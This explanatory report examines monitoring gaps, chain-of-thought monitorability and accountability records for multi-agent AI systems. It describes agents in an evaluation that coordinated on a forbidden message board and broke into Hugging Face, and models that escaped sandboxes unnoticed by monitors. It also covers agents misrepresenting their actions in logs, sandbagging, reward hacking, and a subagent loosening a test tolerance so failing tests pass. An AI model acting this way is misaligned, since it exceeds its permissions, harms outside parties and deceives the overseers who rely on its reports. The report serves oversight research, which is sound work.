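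Combination gaps are hard to close because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of agents. Three subagents make 3 pairs, twenty make 190, and 1,200 make 719,400. Checking every pair might still miss the refund mistake, which involves three agents. Starting from what the components share is more practical. For example, a monitor could collect every action that affected the refund tests, whichever agent took it, and read those actions in order.

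When monitoring misses a problem, a developer can replay the records to find out which gap was responsible. The developer first runs the same monitor on the records of each component that no monitor had been reading. If it raises an alarm, the gap was in coverage. If it doesn't, the developer gives it the related traces together, and if it raises an alarm then, the gap was in combination. If there is still no alarm, either the monitor can't interpret the evidence or, as in Xu's example of the leaked address, the evidence isn't in the record. The developer has to use the monitor that was running at the time, since an improved version might catch the problem for a different reason.

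### The message board at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved all three gaps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses, and intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

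OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report show that its staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert still didn't know about the board |
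| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

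The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. By then, various people at OpenAI had already found the earlier board, the internet access and the compromised service, but the leaders in charge of the response hadn't connected these findings. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

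The agents' own records could be just as fragmentary. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received assignments, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task, to gather information for the rest. Someone who read only one of these agents' transcripts might think its behavior was pointless.

### Why coverage was the main gap

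OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

The agents wrote their reasoning in ordinary language and were often blunt. One described what the group was doing as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Monitors could have seen that something was wrong by reading this reasoning, without any new interpretability technique.

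A monitor also wouldn't have had to be very good, because it would have had so many chances. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the board within hours of the first message. Suppose a monitor caught only 5% of such transcripts, and its misses were independent. The chance that it flagged at least one of the first 50 would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The agents' transcripts resembled one another, so the misses wouldn't be independent and the true figure would be lower. But a large group of agents that all write about the same forbidden message board is easier to catch than one agent acting alone.

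OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been roughly nine days before the actual alert on 19 July.

However, while reviewing the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the monitor it had in early July might have done worse. OpenAI also didn't say how many false alarms the later monitor would have raised over the same period, and METR didn't check OpenAI's claims in its investigation.

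An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, responders received an alert, investigated it, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

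In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues more pessimistically that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one agent's run is different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs. He is right that false alarms could bury the real ones. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and its monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of the agents that were behaving properly, staff would have had around 200 false alarms. But a system that groups related alerts could present dozens that mention the same message board as one serious problem, and Küsters' objection would then be much weaker in a case like this one.

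UK AISI had the same kind of gap as OpenAI. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in the institute's cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed them after adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

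### Reading the record afterwards

Once OpenAI had collected the transcripts, understanding them was difficult. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They used roughly $400,000 of AI computing to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. METR writes that it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

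*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects METR's warnings about its own findings. These include that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that the method would not have been reliable if the analysis agents had been deceptive. The investigators were in much the same position as a main agent with reports from a thousand subagents, except that they could open any transcript to check a claim.

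METR's data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had succeeded in misrepresenting some of their own actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its monitors and automated graders. The two organisations may have counted different things, since an intact log can still give a false picture of what an agent did. An overseer would want a second record, made somewhere the agent can't access.

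### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring depends on how much a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a language model could read other models' chains of thought and catch them subverting tests and deceiving users. It also showed that penalising models for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intentions, so a developer who trains against a monitor can lose the ability to see those intentions in the reasoning.

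*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, provides a standard set of tests and a score. The score multiplies the share of cases with the target behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but clears no good ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the monitor would score 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 with the full record and 0.39 × 0.95 ≈ 0.37 with only summaries. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that leading models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across Guan and colleagues' tests. A monitor that judged 87% of each kind of case correctly would score about 0.76.

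The suite contains three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint that a professor favours one answer, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. A process test uses a problem with only a few known routes to the solution and checks whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can detect something that can be confirmed from the output, such as cheating on a coding task.

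Intervention tests are awkward to score, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a critique by researchers who used the released tests, explains how Guan and colleagues handle this. Suppose a model chooses answer B 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least

(60 − 30) / 60 = 50%

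of the B answers. Nobody can tell which half, so the monitor gets full marks for catching the influence if it flags at least half of them. With a weak hint that raises the figure only from 30% to 31%, it would need to flag just 1 in 31.

To avoid awarding such easy marks, the tests discard questions on which the hint has too little effect, which can leave very few. When the critics ran a hint test on 500 mathematics problems, only 3% to 5% remained on average, depending on the model. The remaining questions also differ between models, so the models' scores aren't directly comparable.

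The critics consider outcome-property tests the most useful for judging whether monitors catch misbehaviour, but they found faults in these too. One coding test sets limits on program length that are meant to be impossible, and counts any model that passes as cheating. One problem had a limit of 96 characters and a reference solution of 1,317, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a legitimate solution in 93. A monitor that correctly cleared the model would have lost marks.

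### When more information doesn't help

Duzan and Stickland note that, in earlier OpenAI work on reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions. Their own study shows how much this advantage can depend on the task.

In one experiment, seven models were given tasks such as choosing a flight, rating a job applicant, answering hard exam questions and writing code. Each prompt included an irrelevant detail that tended to change the model's answer, such as a passing remark about an airline's labour practices. In one version, the prompt also instructed the model to act on this detail and conceal that it had done so. The other version included the detail with no instruction about it.

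The monitor, which used GPT-5, received all the reasoning that each model's provider made available and a description of the exact influence to look for. When the models had instructions to hide the influence, the monitor detected it in 60% to 94% of the cases where their behaviour changed, because they tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. Without such instructions, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the coding tasks.

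When models had no instructions to hide anything, three kinds of task scored 0.16, 0.18 and 0.49 on Guan and colleagues' measure, while coding scored 0.81. A monitor tested only on models told to deceive might therefore look more reliable than it is.

In the everyday choices, Duzan and Stickland added an instruction like one a developer might write to keep a model focused on practical considerations. Detection fell from 16% to 5%, even though the irrelevant detail still influenced the answers. In the same kind of task, detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to work through a long chain of facts to see why the detail mattered, but the monitor still missed about half the cases.

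These influences are mild, and being swayed by a remark about an airline is much less serious than sabotage. The models were also at least a generation behind current ones. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning, so some of its misses may come from what the summary left out. But the experiment resembles a common situation in delegated work. A main agent reads a subagent's report, is swayed by an irrelevant detail, and then gives sensible reasons for its decision that don't mention the detail. A monitor could miss this even with both agents' traces.

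Monitors can also miss more when records are longer. The blog post *Monitoring is a depreciating asset* cites a study, *Classifier Context Rot*, in which three leading models of early 2026 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. The post adds that coding agents already produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, while most tests of monitors use fewer than 100,000.

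This makes a combination gap hard to close. Joining the traces of twenty subagents gives the monitor the evidence it needs, but the monitor has to find that evidence in a record twenty times as long. Alternatively, one monitor could extract the important steps from each trace, and a second could read the extracts together. That would keep the record short, but the second monitor could miss anything the first left out as unimportant, for the reason given in the information argument earlier.

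### AISI's results from December 2026

Chains of thought may also become less informative, as they did with Astra. In AISI's tests of unreleased systems, Taylor and colleagues found that monitorability was in some respects weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the study, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures.

Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, not the 30.9 minutes given in its system card. The models AISI had tested earlier reached at most about 6 minutes, so Astra is far ahead by either figure.

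The change is also faster than the previous trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of tasks that models could complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, so Astra made almost three years' progress in one step if the two measures are comparable.

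A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss whatever a model works out without writing it down. But solving competition problems this way doesn't show that a model could also plan a long project, because competition problems are self-contained, while a project requires many steps that depend on new information.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use, without being instructed to.

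In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

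The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 45%). The 45% better measures what the monitor misses when a model tries to escape, while the 16% is closer to how often the model escaped unnoticed in the test. Neither figure shows how a monitor that also read the model's reasoning would have done. AISI also tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

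*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". At about the same time, OpenAI was extending that monitoring to far more of its work. Both make sense, because reasoning that is becoming less informative is still worth reading while it reveals as much as it did in July.

### What published monitor tests leave out

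METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) explains that a company needs to know how well its monitors work to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent requires, and of what kind. Outsiders need the same information to judge whether the company has done enough.

In a recent study, Hall and Thompson gave several models a set of agent transcripts to audit, which METR staff had labelled by hand. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models instructed to sandbag, and METR had edited those instructions out of the reasoning, so real cases may be harder or easier to spot.

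Suppose a business uses such an auditor on 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of these and raises 495 false alarms, so only 14% of its flags are correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't yet suitable where a business must catch nearly every case, but can be very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate works by subtracting the expected false alarms:

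(5.75% flagged − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%.

This gives the right answer, but it is sensitive to small errors. If the false-alarm rate on these transcripts were 4.5% and the business still assumed 5%, the estimate would fall to about 0.3%.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but a business could easily open a coverage gap this way by accident. If it switched to a newer model as its monitor and the harness treated a refusal as "no problem found", the monitor would stop working while the business thought monitoring had improved.

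Companies publish less about the monitors they use on their own agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have released anything about reviewing agents' transcripts after the fact, and that neither has released enough for outsiders to judge how effective its system is overall. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions.

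Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts reach a person. A later filter can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. But the employees may have noticed only the obvious cases, so the monitor may still miss subtle ones.

The missing figures matter because the losses multiply:

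share of attacks that people act on = share monitored × share flagged × share that reaches a reviewer × share the reviewer escalates.

If a company monitors 80% of its agents' work, its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that work, 75% of those flagged reach a reviewer, and the reviewer escalates 90% of them, people act on only about 49% of all attacks. The company could still truthfully publish the 90% figure for its monitor. In early July, OpenAI did not monitor the evaluations in question by reading chains of thought, so the quality of the monitor made no difference.

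GovAI recommends that companies report each of these shares and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also wants synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, because the other figures mean little otherwise.

A company that followed all this advice could still miss a combination gap if each synthetic attack fitted into a single transcript. To test for such a gap, it could spread an attack across several agents so that each transcript looked harmless alone, as in the shop's refund example, and then measure how often its system connected the transcripts.

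## Records that tie delegated work to someone responsible

If no monitor catches a mistake, the shop usually finds out when something breaks. It then has to establish what happened, why, and who must put it right. *Traceability* is the ability to establish what happened, and an *explanation* gives the reasons for it. *Accountability* means that a particular person or company must answer for the outcome, and that someone else can make them put it right.

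A complete log can provide traceability without accountability. Suppose the shop's log shows that the subagent saw three tests fail at 14:02, changed a setting at 14:05, and saw all 400 tests pass at 14:09. The log shows what the subagent did, but it may give no reason for the change, or a reason that misrepresents how the model made its choice. Who pays if customers get the wrong refunds also depends on contracts and law, not on the log. Accountability can exist without traceability too. If the licence-checking company has promised to cover any loss from a wrong answer, it must pay even if nobody can reconstruct the check.

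### A record of one delegation

An investigator who wasn't there should be able to start from a result and work back to a person. The shop could record Tuesday's two handoffs like this:

| Field | Test run | Licence check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and parent | Task 12, part of task 10 (update the payments library) | Task 13, part of task 10 |
| Authority | The developer's request, under the engineering manager's policy on agents | The same request, and the shop's contract with the other company |
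| Versions | Exact versions of the model, the harness and the test program | The other company's version number for its agent, with no model named |
| Inputs | The written brief and a digital fingerprint of the code | The list of components, with version numbers |
| Permissions | Run tests and edit test settings, until 6 p.m. | Read the list, with no access to the shop's code |
| Result | "All tests pass"; two runs of 400 tests, with 3 failures in the first | "Clear", with the licence texts attached |
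| Full trace | A link to the subagent's transcript, which the shop keeps for a year | The other company's log number, and its promise to produce the log in a dispute |

The harness should take the test counts from the test program's output, since a count supplied by the subagent would be another self-report.

Two weeks after the release, customers complain that their refunds are a few cents short. The investigator can now work backwards:

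1. The release record contains the fingerprint of the released code and points to task 10.
2. Task 10 cites task 12 as evidence that the code was ready. The fingerprints match, so the subagent tested the same code that the shop released.
3. The record for task 12 shows three failures in the first run.
4. The linked transcript shows that the subagent then raised the allowed rounding error from zero to five cents.
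5. The permissions allowed that edit, and the authority field leads to the policy that let agents change test settings, and to the manager who approved it.

The shop now knows what happened and whose decision made it possible. It may still not know why the subagent treated the edit as acceptable. If the authority field had listed only "main agent", the shop could have traced the edit only to software, which can't pay for any damage.

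Recording the version numbers also helps the shop catch mistakes. In the earlier example, the other company checked the licence for version 3 of a component when the shop was installing version 4. If the request named the version and the reply included the licence text, the shop could find that mismatch in its own records.

Existing standards cover much of this. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes things, the activities that produced them, and whoever was responsible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that PROV's "actedOnBehalfOf" relation corresponds exactly to a chain of delegation. The subagent acted on behalf of the main agent, which acted on behalf of the developer. Another W3C standard, Trace Context, carries the task and parent identifiers from one service to the next. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the second version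 of Trace Context was still a draft in late July 2026, whereas version 2.0 of the W3C's format for signed credentials became a full recommendation in May 2025.

Separate fields also make a record easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder with eight fields for each action, including the proposed action, any human approval, the effects and the delegation. They tested it on artificial logs in which they had planted failures. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, and a search for who had delegated the action returned 13. Only one match in each search was correct. Searching by field returned only the correct entry both times. The researchers wrote both the failures and the questions, so a real investigation would probably be messier.

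The recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. A hundred thousand events would fill only about 51 megabytes. Storing and searching the full traces takes more resources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a job with several subagents and thousands of retrieved documents produces a record that is slow to query. One remedy it describes is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. The shop would have to classify editing a test setting as high-risk beforehand to keep full provenance for it.

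### Signatures, sealed logs, attestation and replay

An investigator also needs to know whether the record is genuine. Several techniques can help, but each proves something fairly narrow.

| Technique | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved exactly this text | Whether the text is true |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since the recorder sealed them | Whether they were true and complete to begin with |
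| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded a particular, unmodified program | Whether the program did the job well |
| Replay | The recorded inputs lead to the recorded result again | Whether the inputs were right and the rules sensible |

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the text changes. Each entry stores the hash of the one before it:

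entryₙ contains H(entryₙ₋₁).

If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. No later entry stores the last entry's hash, so in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues the chain detected edits at nine of ten positions but missed those to the last entry. Storing a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries allowed those edits to be detected too.

An operator could still keep two versions of the whole log and show each to different people. To prevent this, the recorder publishes each batch's hash on a public blockchain. The projected cost was $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may not need a blockchain.

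Only the hashes become public. The recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key, so the shop could show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This protects customers' data and suppliers' methods as long as the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the shop to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in that batch becomes readable.

### Who wrote the record

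A record can pass an integrity check and still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness write 28 false records, and the harness's own hash chain verified all of them. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects some replies from the model, such as one that contains several tool calls at once. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing.

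Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Three models reading the records named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so the records were useful. But when Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each record, the model that best told altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

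A second record worked much better. The researchers placed a separate program between the harness and the model to log every message, and also logged each process the agent started and each file it changed. Comparing this second record with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When a model that knew the rules tried to defeat the comparison, the original version missed some false entries, but a repaired version missed none in the final round.

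The ledger has to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, and the version the researchers stored was 2.78 times their size. It also holds a second copy of everything the model read, including any customer data. The model provider's stored copies of calls can serve as a further check. In one set of runs, its copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. A business that asks its provider not to retain data gives up that check.

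These runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the storage needed for a day's work is less certain. Monitoring an agent from the operating system seems to add little computing time. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks an agent's processes and files this way, slowed its test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

It isn't yet clear how a court would treat such records. *When the agent becomes a witness*, ComplexDiscovery's tutorial for legal and security teams, said in autumn 2026 that no court order had yet directly tested whether an agent's log is authentic. It also notes that the people who set retention policies decide, years in advance, which questions a record can be used to answer.

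### Proving who asked for the work

When two companies are involved, each may deny its part. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) designed signed evidence of which company released a given output and whether the other company had authorised the handoff. The agent never holds the signing key, which stays with the software that runs it.

In simpler designs, only the company that does the work signs the link to the company that asked for it. A thief who stole the licence-checking company's key could then forge a request from the shop. Liu and Yu require both companies to sign the link, so the thief would need the shop's key too. But the handoff fails if the shop's signing service doesn't respond.

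Over 30 tasks in which one agent called another and a small local model wrote the answer, the average time was 813 milliseconds with both signatures and 771 without any evidence. With one signature it was 826, so some of these differences are probably noise. The evidence took up 2,096 bytes. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that checking every signature in a chain adds negligible overhead compared with the model calls. Overhead is therefore a weak reason to leave signatures out, although somebody still has to manage the keys and maintain a list of trusted companies.

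### Recording before acting, and replaying afterwards

A harness can block an action until a record of it exists. The system in *Bounded Agents* (2026) records each action, who authorised it and which policy version allowed it before the action runs. The record therefore covers every action that passes through the system, but not those that take another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider this a basic limit of recording in software.

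Hardware attestation could narrow that gap. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a fingerprint of the code they loaded. An outsider could then confirm that the shop's tool calls went through a published, unmodified recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that an attacker might still compromise the chip's key or find a route outside the protected area.

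Replaying a log to check past decisions is most convincing when those decisions follow fixed rules. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system in which every decision to allow or block an action depends only on the log, so an auditor can recompute all of them later. Checking a log of 100 million events took 254.5 seconds. In a lending test, the model approved six loans above its limit. An ordinary agent paid out all six, while a fixed rule in Janus blocked them, and anyone with the log could confirm why.

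While designing the test, Arslan found a fault in a system that had already passed its own audit. The system recorded a person's approval against an attempt rather than the exact proposal, so it counted an approval for 100 as an approval for 1,000,000. An approval field should therefore contain a fingerprint of exactly what the person saw.

Replaying the model itself is harder, because models generate text partly at random and providers retire old versions. A replay normally feeds the model's saved outputs back into the harness. This shows what the harness did with those outputs, but not why the model produced them.

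Suppose the shop used all of these techniques on Tuesday. The subagent reasons that the new library rounds differently, so the old test limit must be out of date. It raises the limit, and the tests pass. The signatures are valid, the log is intact, the chip confirms the right software, and a replay gives the same result. The reasoning is still wrong, because the shop owes its customers those cents. The record might not contain that reasoning, since Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out chains of thought. Their reasons include privacy, intellectual property, and contracts in which model providers may forbid customers to log them.

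### Permissions that shrink with each handoff

Limits on what a subagent may do can prevent some of these problems and make the rest easier to trace. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent never pass on its full authority, only the part that the smaller task needs. If P₀ is what the developer allowed and L₁, L₂ and so on are the limits added at each handoff, the nth agent in the chain may do only

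Pₙ = P₀ ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ,

that is, only what every level permits. They suggest tokens that can enforce this, such as one that opens a single project folder for reading only. Each agent can add restrictions before passing the token on but can't remove any.

In the payments example, the main agent could have let the subagent run tests but not edit settings. The subagent would then have had to report three failures or ask for more authority, and either would have alerted the main agent to the problem.

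Permissions can also expire. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a credential lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and its owner can revoke it early. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions such as a region, a maximum number of handoffs, or approval by several people. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel permissions all the way down the chain if an agent behaves suspiciously.

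If an agent with a $50,000 spending limit gives each of five subagents the same limit, no subagent can spend more than its parent could, but together they could spend $250,000. The system needs one shared count of the money spent. Permissions also can't stop an agent from using legitimate access badly. If the shop's subagent needs to edit test settings for a good reason, the same permission lets it make a bad edit.

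When work passes between companies, the shop often can't watch the last company in the chain, and its supplier may not want to reveal who that is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each company monitor the next and send a signed summary back up the chain, with an outside body certifying that each company's monitoring is sound. This protects trade secrets, but the shop learns about the last company's work only secondhand.

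Responsibility would follow the same route. If the database company's error made the licence check wrong, the shop would claim against the licence-checking company, which would then claim against the database company. Neither supplier could avoid liability by blaming its own subcontractor. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money, so in practice a company has to cover that liability, and the record should name the company.

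### Legal responsibility without evidence of reasoning

Contracts can't settle every case, because a stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with anyone in the chain. Cullen O'Keefe and the legal scholar Christoph Winter addressed the wider legal problem in *Suspicious Minds*, published in the online journal Lawfare on 18 November 2026. They argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that "advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability."

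They begin with several incidents from 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

The argument is strongest where liability depends on someone's state of mind. An article in Just Security explains that criminal liability typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully. Because AI is unpredictable, developers are arguably shielded from such a finding, leaving victims but no obvious person to punish. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes a similar point about hacking law, which assumes that a human intended the break-in.

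An agent's reasoning can be evidence about its developer, though it isn't the developer's own state of mind. It might show that the agent was following an instruction, or that it had shown the same intention in a dozen earlier runs that the company could have read. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read agents describing their own conduct as unauthorised. If the agents had reasoned in a form nobody could read, the investigators would still have had records of their actions, but much less evidence of why they took them.

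Strict liability challenges this argument because it makes a company pay for certain harms it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. Many legal systems already apply some form of it to defective products. If a law made the deployer strictly liable for its agents, a customer whose refund was too small would need to show that they lost money, that the shop's agent caused the loss, and that the shop deployed the agent. Nobody would need to know the subagent's reasoning. Making that reasoning harder to read wouldn't help the shop's defence, though it might under a rule that requires proof of carelessness.

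So unreadable reasoning doesn't by itself prevent the law from assigning responsibility. In the experiment on buyers and sellers described earlier, liability changed sellers' behaviour even though buyers never saw how sellers chose a treatment. But strict liability still depends on traceability, because a victim who can't connect an attack to a particular company has nobody to sue.

Liability also works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, and insurers might then insist on readable reasoning before offering cover.

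Refunds also don't help the shop prevent the next mistake, because it can refund every customer and still not know whether the subagent misunderstood the rounding rule or was just trying to make the tests pass. The shop would need to write a clearer brief in the first case and use a different model in the second. O'Keefe and Winter's claim therefore holds up well for punishment and correction, but less well for compensation.

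Existing law may not provide even compensation. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. If only deployers were liable, the shop would pay for faults in a model it cannot inspect or retrain.

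*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building obedience to the law into the agent. A company that claimed to have done so would still need evidence that its agents comply.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, which would be too soon if those transcripts were the required logs.

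Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

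| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as judging creditworthiness or job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by Annex I, such as machinery or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The shop's coding agent probably falls into neither group, though a bank's lending agent could well fall into the first. Even then, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 of the Act doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A log written only by the harness might comply, even though nobody outside could check it. Technical standards may require more. *AUDITA* (2026) cites a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft specifies hash-chained audit records for agents and maps them to Article 12, but these records also have only one writer, and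 signatures are optional.

### Why a human reviewer is not enough

A business might comply with the oversight duty by appointing someone to approve the agent's work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, explains why that often fails. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, it concludes that a reviewer needs enough knowledge of the system, a clear enough view of what it does, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Developers tend to provide ways of intervening, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and visibility a person needs to decide when to use them.

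In one study, five agents worked together to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer this simple question, they exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone responsible for twenty such answers a day would need ten hours to read the messages, before checking whether any of them were true.

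Reviewing the answer alone can miss the problem. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

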